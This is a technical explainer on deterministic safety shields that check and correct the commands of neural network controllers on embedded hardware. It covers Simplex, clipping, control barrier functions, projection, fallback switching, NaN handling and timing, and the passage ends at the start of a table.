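# Deterministic safety shields for neural controllers on embedded hardware

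## What is a safety shield, and why does a neural controller need one?

A safety shield is a small conventional program that sits between a neural network and the motors, valves or heaters it commands. It checks each command before it reaches the hardware, then passes it on, changes it or replaces it. Engineers add a shield when a machine can hurt people or damage itself and nobody can show in advance that the network's commands will always be safe. The idea is at least thirty years old and did not begin with neural networks. One early version let engineers safely update the software of feedback control and radar systems while they were running. People in many other fields have since reinvented the idea. Neural controllers now run on microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside appliances, drones and motor drives, so a shield often has to fit on the same sort of chip.

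### The control loop

A motor-driven cart runs on a rail with a solid stop at the end. A sensor measures the cart's position and speed, a controller computes a motor command from the measurement, and the motor applies the command. This feedback control loop repeats with a fresh measurement after a fixed time called the period, which is 10 milliseconds at 100 Hz. A conventional controller is often a short formula that an engineer can analyse on paper, whereas a neural controller is a long sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, with numerical weights learned in training. The *inference engine* is the software that runs the network, together with any accelerator it uses. The *proposed command* is the network's output before a shield acts on it.

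Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, built a neural controller into PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones. Their network runs on the flight controller's microcontroller, replaces the autopilot's chain of conventional controllers and directly outputs speed setpoints for the motors. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a single network that is trained to fly almost any quadrotor and runs on the microcontrollers of even the tiniest ones. The networks in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) run at 50 or 100 Hz on a 128 MHz Cortex-M33, a common low-power processor core, with between 536 bytes and 7.5 kilobytes of permanent storage and at most 304 bytes of working memory.

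### Why the output is hard to bound

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) states that developers in commercial aviation must show that safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so test flights alone cannot supply the evidence. Developers must also analyse the design itself, and this is difficult for a trained network because its weights do not correspond to separate rules that an engineer could check one at a time. Good behaviour on two tested inputs does not guarantee good behaviour on the inputs between them, and testing every input is infeasible for a controller that uses a camera. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and with 256 levels for each value, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

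Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a stated property for every input, works on some neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues cite several tools for it but conclude that neural controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Four years later, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still see severe scaling problems with large neural components. (A cyber-physical system, or CPS, is a machine under computer control.) They also note that the property to prove is hard to specify, because safety requirements are about objects and distances while the network's inputs are pixels.

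A proof may well be feasible for a network of a few hundred bytes. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a runtime guard when developers can exhaustively verify the main controller, or when a simple controller would do the job, because the guard adds cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for an attacker. That advice is sound, but a proof about a neural network covers only one set of weights and no longer applies once someone retrains it. The verification of a shield does not depend on the controller, so developers need not repeat it after an update to the network.

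### Why the answer arrives at varying times

A good command that arrives late can be as harmful as a bad one, because the cart keeps rolling under the old command until the new one arrives. On the larger boards used for edge AI, the network typically runs on a graphics processor (GPU) under Linux. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps that take up time in this setup. New sensor data raises an interrupt. A driver in the operating system's kernel handles it and notifies the control program, which waits for the scheduler to give it a processor core. The program then submits work to the GPU through another driver and its queue, waits for notice that the work has finished, and only then sends the command. Any of these steps can take longer when the machine is busy with something else.

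Linux has partial remedies. The PREEMPT_RT patches make most of the kernel interruptible, and core isolation reserves processor cores for urgent work. But the path still runs through the kernel and the scheduler, and small boards have few cores to reserve. Real-time operating systems give stronger guarantees, but most don't support GPU software. Sinha and colleagues at NVIDIA instead moved the whole loop onto the GPU. In a camera-to-display application at 60 frames per second, this cut the variation in software processing time from 1.70 to 0.01 milliseconds.

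*AEG* (2026) reports a similar effect from running a network without an operating system. The standard deviation of its inference time was 0.03% of the mean, against 0.63% with Vitis AI, a standard inference framework. Much of the variation therefore comes from scheduling and coordination, and comparatively little from the network's arithmetic. A small network running alone on a microcontroller may have quite regular timing, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that a controller can fall into an infinite loop and produce no command.

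### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Engineers use "deterministic" for two largely unrelated properties. A program is deterministic in value if the same input always gives the same output, and deterministic in time if the output always arrives within a known time limit.

A network whose outputs are deterministic can still take widely varying times to compute them. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (Swami and Chougule, 2026) reports timings for one image-recognition network, MobileNetV2, run on a Jetson Orin Nano under Linux with the same input every time. On the GPU, with NVIDIA's TensorRT software, inference took 1.23 milliseconds on average over 500 samples, but the longest took 3.9. With another program putting a light load on memory, the longest of 2,000 samples took 6.8. On the board's CPU, with ONNX Runtime, the times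 ranged from about 80 to 250 milliseconds. The average time therefore could not guarantee when a result would arrive. The paper recorded only times and did not compare outputs, but the outputs agree because the weights are fixed, no step is random, and the same operations on the same numbers give the same result, although parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from run to run and so alter the last digits.

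Steady timing is also not enough to show that a controller is deterministic. In one of the five processor runs under memory load, the times settled at 198 milliseconds with a standard deviation of only 3.5 milliseconds. In the other four, under the same load, the standard deviation was 34 to 46 milliseconds. A developer who had seen only the steady run would have wrongly concluded that timing was stable under load. Even a routine with perfectly steady timing can be useless as a controller, for example if it waits exactly one millisecond and returns a random number. A deterministic safety shield needs both deterministic timing and deterministic output.

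### The shield's place in the loop

The shield sits after the network and before the actuator. In mathematical terms it is a function of two things, the measured state *x* of the machine and the proposed command, and it returns the command that the actuator will receive:

*u*_actual = *S*(*x*, *u*_proposed)

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the shield must first keep the machine within its safety constraints and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the proposed command. When the cart is far from the stop, the shield passes the network's command through unchanged. When the cart is near the stop and moving fast, the shield limits the command or substitutes braking. The shield doesn't depend on the network's internals, so verifying it gets no harder as the network grows. The guarantee covers any output from the network, but only as long as the measurement is right and the machine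 behaves as the designer's model predicts.

Mehmood and colleagues note that checking only whether the next state is safe is not enough, because machines have inertia and a correction may come too late. For example, a cart moving at full speed a few inches from the stop has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision.

Several terms overlap with "shield". A *runtime monitor* watches the system while it runs and may only raise an alarm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, stresses that an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has the authority to intervene. A *safety filter* has that authority. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines it as a mechanism that continuously monitors the system and modifies intended actions when it detects a risk. That definition is nearly identical to that of a shield, and the survey *Learning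 Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the two terms as synonyms. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a safety filter, which minimally modifies a command, from *runtime assurance*, which switches to a trusted backup. More commonly, runtime assurance means the whole practice of guarding an unverified controller with a trusted monitor and a backup, and a shield is one way of doing it.

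### From Simplex to shielding

The Simplex architecture is an early and well-known design of this kind. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a solution for industrial and defence systems whose owners had become afraid to update them. Its first uses were in feedback control and radar. In one of the paper's anecdotes, researchers at a plant had found a better process and proved it on a pilot line, but the line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped production.

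The usual protection is to run identical software on several computers and have them vote on the output, but this does not help here because every copy has the same design errors. Voting also creates what the report calls the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the improvement, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the upgrade brings the system down.

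Simplex drops the requirement that the controllers agree. An *advanced controller*, which may be new and unproven, normally runs the machine. A simpler *baseline controller* stands by, and a *decision module* switches to it when the advanced controller's command could lead to a safety violation. Only the baseline controller and the decision module need to be trustworthy. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and inserted whatever bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, control could improve but not get worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the method to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

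Sha later condensed the principle into the phrase "using simplicity to control complexity", and Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, while a slow one is proven correct. The fast program runs under a timer and can rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a single pass through the list checks that it is in order. The slow program sorts the list only if the check fails or the timer runs out, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

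For safety, it is enough to check that the simple controller could still recover from the state a command would produce. Checking whether the command is the *right* one is often impossible, unlike checking the output of a sort. Sha finds the same arrangement in the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated normal controller should stay within the range that a secondary controller, based on the 747's older, well-understood control laws, can handle. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, treats Simplex more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

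Hobbs and colleagues note that many fields have reinvented the practice under different names, so Simplex is only one of its roots. Aerospace engineers call it runtime assurance, and in their field the unverified controller can be a person. The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in the autumn of 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's designers had ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere", and that order proved critical to its acceptance.

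The word "shield" comes from computer science. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied an earlier proposal by Bloem and others to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The shield is built from a formal specification, such as "a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds", and a coarse model of the surroundings. An algorithm works out beforehand which actions could lead to a state where a violation can no longer be avoided. A car heading towards a cliff, for example, must brake long before the edge. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or check the action it has chosen and correct it only if it is unsafe. A finished network on a microcontroller is no longer learning, so the natural choice is to check its actions afterwards.

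### Terms and demands

A *safe state* is one the machine can stay in without unacceptable danger. For the cart it is standing still with the brakes on, and for a small drone it is resting on the ground. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying a group of them in non-intersecting circles until a human can step in. How easily a machine reaches its safe state largely determines how much the shield has to do. If cutting the power is always harmless, the shield needs very little machinery.

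A *fallback controller* is a simple, trusted controller that can take over when the proposed command is unacceptable or missing. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with the emergency and hand control back as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which continue the task at lower performance. For missing commands, Mehmood and colleagues propose applying a default command after a time limit.

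A *watchdog* is an independent timer that resets or disables the system unless the running program services it correctly and on time. It catches a program that has stopped or slowed down, but it cannot catch one that sends the wrong command on time, so the shield has to do that. Some writers on Simplex use the word for the safety monitor itself, but in embedded engineering it means the timer.

An *integrity level* is a grade in a safety standard that sets how rigorously developers must build a function and how rarely it may fail. In the aviation software standard DO-178B, the highest is Level A. Sha describes an autopilot certified to Level A that takes its steering commands from a flight guidance system too complex to reach a level above C. The flight control system as a whole must still meet Level A. A shielded neural controller has the same structure, with the network in place of the guidance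 system.

When the safety case for an unverified network depends on a shield, the shield must meet four engineering requirements. It must deliver its command within a known time in every cycle. It must use a fixed amount of memory, laid out before the program starts. Its developers must test it on every possible input, or on a smaller set they have proved to be an adequate substitute. And it must be independent of the network and the inference engine, so that no single fault can disable both the controller and the shield.

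## What should the shield do with an unsafe command?

The shield should use the simplest response that keeps the machine safe, because a shield that computes little is easier to time, store, test and keep separate from the network. It can clip the command to a range, replace it with zero, move it to the nearest safe command, or switch to a fallback controller. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups such responses into replacement and projection.

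### Clipping

Clipping forces a command into a range from *lo* to *hi*:

*u* = max(*lo*, min(*hi*, *p*))

Here *p* is the proposed command and *u* is the command that reaches the actuator. The formula takes two comparisons and, for a single motor, gives the nearest allowed command. Hobbs and colleagues call this hard clamping and list smooth alternatives, such as the function tanh for a range from −1 to 1. Smooth versions have no sharp corner at the limit, but they alter safe commands. For example, tanh turns 0.5 into 0.46. A shield should leave safe commands alone, so hard clamping is the better choice.

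Choosing the range is the difficult part, and for the cart the right range depends on its position. The network proposes a speed towards the end stop, and the motor drive (the electronics that power the motor) brings the cart to the speed the shield lets through. Let *d* be the distance to the stop and *b* = 2 m/s² the cart's guaranteed braking deceleration. The reaction delay *t* is 20 milliseconds: 3 for sensing, 1 for computing, up to 10 while the old command stays in force until the next period, and 6 for the actuator to respond.

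A cart at speed *u* covers *u*·*t* during the delay and then needs *u*²/(2*b*) to brake to a standstill. At the largest allowed speed, these two distances together use up exactly the distance available:

*u*·*t* + *u*²/(2*b*) = *d*

Multiplying by 2*b* gives the quadratic equation *u*² + 2*bt*·*u* − 2*bd* = 0, and its positive solution is

*u* = −*bt* + √(*b*²*t*² + 2*bd*)

At *d* = 0.25 m, *bt* is 0.04 m/s and the square root is 1.0008, so the limit is about 0.96 m/s. The delay takes up 19 mm of the 250 mm, and braking takes up the other 231 mm. Without any delay, the limit would be exactly 1 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same kind of curve, without a delay, for a car approaching a wall.

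A constant speed limit cannot replace the curve. If the limit were 0.96 m/s for the whole rail, a cart moving at that speed 5 centimetres from the stop would hit it at 0.89 m/s, even if the shield ordered full braking at once. A constant limit that is safe down to 1 centimetre from the stop would hold the cart to 0.16 m/s along the whole rail, although 3.96 m/s is safe at a distance of 4 metres.

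The formula assumes that the brakes deliver 2 m/s² with the heaviest load on the most slippery rail, that the delay never exceeds 20 milliseconds, and that the stop does not move towards the cart. It also assumes that the sensor never overestimates the distance, so the designer subtracts the sensor's largest possible error from each reading. The last assumption is that the cart travels no faster than *u* during the delay. In practice it can travel slightly faster, because it is still following higher commands from the previous periods. The limit falls by less than 0.02 m/s per period, so if the drive slows the cart at 2 m/s² or more, the extra travel is less than half a millimetre. Subtracting one more millimetre from the distance covers this.

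Clipping the command is not enough if the cart is already too fast, perhaps because the drive overshot or somebody pushed the cart. A lower target speed might then slow it only gently. The shield therefore also compares the *measured* speed with the limit and commands full braking if the cart exceeds it. The whole shield is short:

```
// Units: mm and mm/s. Positive speeds point towards the stop.
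// limit[i] = largest allowed speed at i mm, rounded down
// d = distance in whole mm, rounded down, after subtracting margins

shield(d, v, p, fresh):
    if not fresh:                       return FULL_BRAKE
    if not (d >= 0 and d <= 4095):      return FULL_BRAKE
    if not (p >= -4000 and p <= 4000):  return FULL_BRAKE
    L = limit[d]
    if not (v <= L):                    return FULL_BRAKE
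    if p > L:                           return L
    return p
```

The table `limit` replaces the square root with a single lookup. It has 4,096 two-byte entries, one for each millimetre of a rail about 4 metres long, and takes up 8 kilobytes. Entry 250, for example, is 960. The distance and the limit are both rounded down, so the table never allows more than the formula does. The code protects one end of the rail, and a mirrored copy protects the other.

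Clipping works less well when the parts of a command need to stay in proportion. Suppose a machine moves in two directions, each with a limit of 1, and the network outputs (3, 1). Clipping each axis separately gives (1, 1), which changes the angle of motion from 18 to 45 degrees from the first axis. The machine then leaves the planned path and may hit something the path avoided. Dividing both parts by 3 instead gives (1, 0.33), which keeps the direction and respects both limits.

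### Nulling

Nulling is simpler still. The shield passes the command if it is safe and sends zero otherwise. This works only if zero leads to a safe state, which depends on what the command controls. A zero speed command instructs the drive to stop the cart, but a zero motor force lets the cart coast, so a cart travelling at 0.96 m/s rolls into the stop at nearly that speed.

Other machines need power to stay safe. A raised robot arm with zero torque falls under its own weight unless a brake holds it, and a drone with zero thrust drops almost 5 metres in the first second. A cooling valve that closes at zero can let the equipment overheat. The designer therefore has to choose a safe command for each machine. For the arm, this could be the torque that balances gravity or a signal that engages the brake.

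Even where a zero command is safe, nulling (replacing the unsafe command with zero) changes the command more than necessary. If the network outputs 0.97 m/s when the limit is 0.96 m/s, clipping reduces the command by about 1%, while nulling stops the cart.

### Control barrier functions and projection

Often a safety requirement applies to a combination of commands, so no separate range for each motor expresses it. A *control barrier function* turns such a requirement into a limit on the commands. It is a function *h* of the machine's state that is non-negative in the safe region. The shield requires that *h* never fall too quickly:

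d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k*·*h*

Here *k* is a positive constant and *t* is time. Far inside the safe region *h* is large and may fall fast. At the boundary *h* is zero and may not fall at all, so the machine cannot cross it. (Hobbs and colleagues allow any increasing function that is zero at zero in place of *k*·*h*.)

For many machines the state changes at a rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where the first term is what happens without any command and the second is the command's effect. The rate of change of *h* is then also a fixed part plus a part proportional to the command. Moving the fixed part to the right-hand side gives a constraint of the form

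*w*·*u* ≥ *c*

where *w* and *u* are lists of numbers with one entry per actuator, and *w*·*u* is the sum of the products of matching entries. At every cycle the shield calculates *w* and *c* afresh from the measured state.

The cart can serve as an example if its command is an acceleration *a* instead of a speed. Ignoring the delay, a suitable function is *h* = 2*bd* − *v*², where *v* is the speed towards the stop. It is zero exactly when the cart needs all the remaining distance to brake. Its rate of change is −2*v*(*b* + *a*), so for a cart moving towards the stop the constraint becomes

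*a* ≤ *k*·*h*/(2*v*) − *b*

At the boundary, where *h* is zero, the cart must brake at the full 2 m/s². At *d* = 0.25 m and *v* = 0.5 m/s, *h* is 0.75. With *k* = 10 per second, the cart may still accelerate at up to 5.5 m/s², but with *k* = 2 per second it must slow down at 0.5 m/s² or more. Raising *k* makes the shield intervene later and more abruptly.

Choosing *h* is the hard part. The distance *h* = *d* places no limit on the command, because its rate of change is −*v*, which does not contain the acceleration. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, describe the same problem for shields that work on a grid of positions, where a single position does not reveal the speed. Their shields can also limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but they need memory. They must record two positions to limit acceleration and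 three to limit jerk, and Cano and colleagues prove that no shorter record is enough.

Once the shield has the constraint, it looks for the safe command nearest to the proposed one, which mathematicians call the *projection*. If *w*·*p* ≥ *c*, the proposed command is already safe and *u* = *p*. Otherwise the nearest safe command lies on the boundary *w*·*u* = *c*, and the shortest way there runs at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction of *w*. So *u* = *p* + *s*·*w* for some number *s*. Substituting this into *w*·*u* = *c* gives *w*·*p* + *s*|*w*|² = *c*, where |*w*|² is the sum of the squares of the entries of *w*, and therefore *s* = (*c* − *w*·*p*)/|*w*|². One formula covers both cases:

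*u* = *p* + *w*·max(0, *c* − *w*·*p*)/|*w*|²

Suppose the two parts of the command (3, 1) may add up to at most 2, which means *w* = (−1, −1) and *c* = −2. The formula gives (2, 0), which is 1.41 from the proposal. The clipped command (1, 1) also meets the constraint but is 2 away. Like clipping, projection can change the command's direction, so a designer who needs the original direction has to scale the command to (1.5, 0.5), which is 1.58 away. If the parts have different units, such as metres per second and degrees, "nearest" has no meaning until the designer gives each part a weight.

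The formula divides by zero if *w* is zero. In that state the command has no influence on *h*, so the constraint holds for every command if *c* is zero or less and for none otherwise. The shield has to test for this case separately.

### What actuator limits add

Projection may produce a command that the motors cannot carry out. Suppose two motors hold up a platform and must together pull with at least 2 newtons, so *w* = (1, 1) and *c* = 2. The network proposes (1, 0), and projection changes it to (1.5, 0.5). If each motor can pull with at most 1.2 newtons, clipping this result gives (1.2, 0.5), a total of 1.7 newtons, so the platform sinks. The shield should instead keep the first motor at 1.2 and raise the second to 0.8.

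*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) generalizes this redistribution to one safety constraint and any number of actuators. In each round, the shield calculates the correction, fixes every actuator that would exceed its limit, and shares the remainder among the others. It never has to release a fixed actuator, so *n* actuators need at most *n* rounds. The method requires the proposed command to be within the actuator limits. Clipping the command to those limits first does not always work, because it can change how the method shares out the correction. The paper gives a second, slightly longer algorithm for commands outside the limits.

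Sometimes no allowed command meets the constraint. To find out, the shield sets every actuator to whichever of its limits helps most and adds up the result:

*M* = Σ max(*wᵢ*·*loᵢ*, *wᵢ*·*hiᵢ*)

The constraint is achievable exactly when *M* ≥ *c*. The platform's *M* is 2.4, so the motors can provide 2 newtons but not 2.5. This test is useful because a general-purpose optimization solver can fail to return an answer either because the problem is impossible or because of a numerical difficulty. In the benchmark by Autenrieb and colleagues, MATLAB's interior-point solver failed on seven of 1,920 solvable problems, all near the actuators' limits. The new method solved all 1,920 and recognized all 640 impossible ones.

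When no available command can meet the constraint, setting every actuator to its most helpful limit comes closest, but safety is no longer guaranteed. It is better to choose *h* so that some available command always meets the constraint in the safe region. The cart's function does this because full braking, *a* = −*b*, meets the constraint everywhere in that region. This works because *b* is the braking that the cart can guarantee.

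Many actuators also have rate limits, which restrict how fast a command may change. Autenrieb and colleagues calculate the *change* from the previous command and apply the tighter of the command and rate limits. A separate rate limiter placed after the shield is dangerous because it can weaken braking. If it lets the cart's speed command change by only 0.01 m/s per 10-millisecond period, the cart brakes at 1 m/s², half the deceleration used in the stopping-distance formula. Engineers must either exempt braking from the limiter or use the lower figure for *b*.

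Autenrieb and colleagues tested their method in a simulated aircraft with four control surfaces, each with limited deflection and rate. The controller's target angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was 0.39 radians, above the safety limit of 0.24. The aircraft reached 0.41 without the filter but stayed within the limit at every recorded sample with it. The filter changed 1,088 of 2,200 commands. The filter and the simulated aircraft used the same simple model, so the test shows that the arithmetic works but not how well the filter performs when its model is inaccurate.

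Rounding can also cause errors close to a limit, because the computed result may satisfy *w*·*u* ≥ *c* when the exact result falls just short. The benchmark's largest shortfall was about 6 × 10⁻¹², but many microcontrollers calculate with about seven significant digits instead of sixteen, so their shortfalls can be larger. Adding a small safety margin to *c* usually covers the error. Autenrieb and colleagues describe a stricter check that calculates guaranteed lower bounds and accepts a command only if these are non-negative.

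### Several constraints at once

Correcting a command to satisfy one constraint can violate another. In the platform example, the proposed command (1, 0) violated only the demand for 2 newtons, but correcting it pushed the first motor past its limit. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) gives a condition that rules this out. If the proposed command violates a single constraint, the simple formula is exact as long as the product of that constraint's *w* with every other constraint's *w* is zero or positive. The platform doesn't meet this condition, because the product for the 2-newton demand and the first motor's upper limit is −1.

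Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, give an exact formula for any number of constraints. At the nearest safe command, some constraints hold with equality, and these are called *active*. The others have room to spare. If *W* is a matrix with the *w* of each active constraint as a row, and *c* is now the list of their limits, then in the unweighted case

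*u* = *p* + *W*ᵀ(*WW*ᵀ)⁻¹(*c* − *Wp*)

With one active constraint, this is the earlier formula. The difficulty is finding which constraints are active. The shield can test a guess with little computation. The resulting command must satisfy all the other constraints, and every entry of (*WW*ᵀ)⁻¹(*c* − *Wp*) must be non-negative, which means that each active constraint pushes the command away from the unsafe side. But there may be many guesses to test. By Goel's count, 2 actuators and 10 constraints give 56 candidate sets. One of the simulations by Mestres and colleagues has three quadrotors flying among 16 obstacles, with 9 command values and 72 constraints, for which the same counting method gives about 99 billion sets.

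Mestres and colleagues avoid most of this search by trying the previous cycle's active set first, since a machine's state changes little from one cycle to the next. The filter searches again or calls an optimization program only if that guess fails. It did so in 8 of 3,000 cycles in a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, and in 112 of 2,000 cycles with the quadrotors, where it ran 6.74 times faster on average than a filter that called the optimization program every time.

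The average saving is large, but a shield with a deadline must still allow enough time for the slow cycles. The formula also assumes that some command satisfies all the constraints. To ensure that the filter can always return a command in the aircraft example, Mestres and colleagues added slack variables, which let it break a constraint at a penalty. The constraint is then no longer strictly guaranteed. They also note that a machine can leave the safe region between samples, and refer to tighter constraints that prevent this. The cart's formula already allows for it by counting the 10-millisecond hold as part of the delay. On a small microcontroller, a design with one or two constraints and a fixed formula is much easier to justify.

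### Switching to a fallback controller

Every shield needs some kind of fallback, because there is nothing to clip or project when the command is missing. In the simplest switching rule, the shield predicts the next state *F*(*x*, *p*) that the proposed command would produce and compares it with a set *S* of states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe:

*u* = *p* if *F*(*x*, *p*) is in *S*, and *u* = *u*_fallback(*x*) otherwise

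For the cart, the fallback is full braking and *S* is the region below the speed curve. Hobbs and colleagues show that if the model is right and the machine starts in *S*, this rule keeps it there permanently. The shield passes each command that leads to another state in *S* and replaces any other with the fallback, which by definition keeps the machine in *S*.

For more complicated machines, *S* may be impossible to write as a formula or table. The shield can then simulate the fallback controller in every cycle. It starts from the predicted next state, runs the model forward for a fixed number of steps, and checks that every step is safe and that the last one reaches a known safe state. This works well in changing surroundings, but it takes far more computing, and predictions become less accurate further into the future. An unverified program can also propose recovery plans, because the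 machine can always carry out the last plan that passed the check.

Switching suits machines with a small number of recovery manoeuvres that engineers can test beforehand. The F-16's system for avoiding the ground has one such manoeuvre, and a related system for avoiding other aircraft has nine. Switching is abrupt, though, because the fallback replaces the whole command even when a small correction would have been enough. Fallbacks can also conflict. For example, an aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground may leave its permitted airspace. The designer therefore has to rank the dangers or write one fallback that handles them together.

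### Rapid switching at the boundary

A shield can switch back and forth many times a second when the machine is close to a limit. Suppose the network keeps proposing full speed as the cart approaches the stop. The shield clips the command to the speed limit, but the limit falls as the cart advances, so after a period or two the measured speed is too high and the brake comes on. Real brakes are usually stronger than their guaranteed minimum. At 4 m/s² the cart loses 0.04 m/s per period while the limit falls by less than 0.02, so the cart's speed soon drops below the limit. The shield then releases the brake, the drive speeds the cart up again, and the cycle repeats. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators and disturb other components.

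The usual fix is *hysteresis*, using different thresholds for switching on and off. The cart's brake could come on when the speed exceeds the limit and stay on until the speed is 0.1 m/s below it or the cart has stopped. This adds one stored bit to the shield and doubles the number of cases to test. The designer can also clip commands to 0.05 m/s below the limit and leave the braking threshold at the limit. The limit falls by less than 0.04 m/s in two periods, so a cart that follows its commands never triggers the brake.

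Hobbs and colleagues mention two other remedies. The shield can gradually blend the proposed command into the fallback as the machine nears the boundary, or it can latch, which means it keeps using the fallback until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's reset. Latching is the safest choice after a fault, but it is a nuisance if the cart only came slightly too close to its limit.

### Invalid and stale commands

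Floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions in a computer, include a special value called "not a number" (NaN), which results from operations such as taking the square root of −1. According to the GNU C Library manual page *Infinity and NaN*, NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to any value, including itself. A typical clipping statement, "if *p* is greater than the limit, set *p* to the limit", therefore leaves NaN unchanged. The C function fmax, however, returns its other argument when one is NaN, so a clip built from fmax and fmin can turn NaN into a command for full speed in reverse.

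In October 2020, a driverless car in the Roborace series drove off the start line and straight into a wall because its steering command was NaN. *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020) quotes a team engineer as explaining that the command had become NaN on an earlier lap with a human driver. According to Hackaday's *Fail Of The Week* (2020), the module meant to keep values within bounds let the NaN through, and the car's data bus turned it into a very large number. The steering then locked to the right. The NaN appeared on the team's monitors, but among about 1,500 other values, and every warning indicator was green.

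The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University advises programmers to check floating-point inputs for NaN and infinity. The widely used MISRA rules for C also forbid calculations that produce either value undetected, and IAR's *MISRAC2012-Dir-4.15* lists this directive as required. A simple defence is to test whether a value is acceptable instead of whether it is too large. The cart's code does this with conditions such as "not (*p* ≥ −4000 and *p* ≤ 4000)". If *p* is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the whole condition is true and the cart brakes. Engineers must also avoid compiler settings that assume NaN never occurs, because the compiler may then remove the checks.

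Infinity is easier to catch than NaN. The shield should treat it as a missing command and use the fallback, because a network that outputs infinity has malfunctioned. Clipping would instead turn infinity into a valid speed. Once the values have passed the checks, the shield can convert them to integers, which have no NaN or infinity.

A command can also be valid but old, for example when the network has crashed and its last output is still in memory. The network can attach a counter that increases with each new command, and if the counter stops for more than a set number of cycles, the shield switches to the fallback. An old speed command will not drive the cart into the stop, because the shield clips it to the current limit every cycle, but a drone that keeps repeating an old tilt command soon flies off course.

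For the cart, an old measurement is more dangerous than an old command because the shield calculates the limit from it. If the distance reading is 50 milliseconds older than the delay allows for, a cart at 0.96 m/s is 48 millimetres closer to the stop than the shield assumes, and would hit it at about 0.44 m/s despite full braking. The value `fresh` in the cart's code must therefore cover the sensor readings as well as the network's command.

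## How can the shield be guaranteed to answer in time?

### Execution time, response time and reaction delay

The cart's safety depends on how long the whole machine takes to react, so limiting the time spent on the shield's code is not enough. *Execution time* is the time the processor spends running the shield's code. *Response time* runs from the moment the shield is due to start until it finishes, so it also includes any time the processor spends on other work. The *reaction delay* is the longest time from a change in the world until the corrected command takes effect, so it also includes the sensor and actuator delays and the wait for the next period. The cart's reaction delay of 20 milliseconds includes 1 millisecond for computing, so the shield's response time must never exceed that.

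Suppose the reaction delay rises to 50 milliseconds and the shield accounts for it. In the formula for the speed limit, *bt* grows from 0.04 to 0.1 m/s, and the limit at 0.25 m from the stop falls from about 0.96 to 0.90 m/s. The cart is about 6% slower there and remains safe. If the shield still assumes 20 milliseconds, however, the cart travels another 29 mm before it starts to brake and hits the stop at about 0.34 m/s.

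A shield on a remote computer also has to work with measurements that are already old when they arrive. Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026), in *Where to Put Safety?*, compared a filter on the machine with safety constraints in a remote controller that predicts the machine's present state from an old measurement. Disturbances during the delay make the prediction less accurate. Under their formula, a known delay of two periods cuts the disturbance that the machine can tolerate to a third, if prediction errors neither grow nor shrink from one step to the next and the constraint only requires the next state to be safe. Unpredictable extra delay reduces it further. The remote controller can plan ahead and avoid obstacles earlier, so Beger and colleagues propose using both, but the last check should run on the machine.

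Some designers make the delay constant instead of just limiting it. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) describes the *logical execution time* method, in which the program always applies its command at the start of the next period, however early it finishes. This helps a controller whose design assumes one fixed delay. The cart's shield doesn't need a constant delay, because its formula is safe for any delay up to the assumed maximum. Waiting for the next period would add 9 milliseconds and lower the speed limit at 0.25 m to 0.94 m/s.

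### Why the same code takes varying times

Six causes account for most of the variation:

| Cause | Effect | Remedy in a shield |
|---|---|---|
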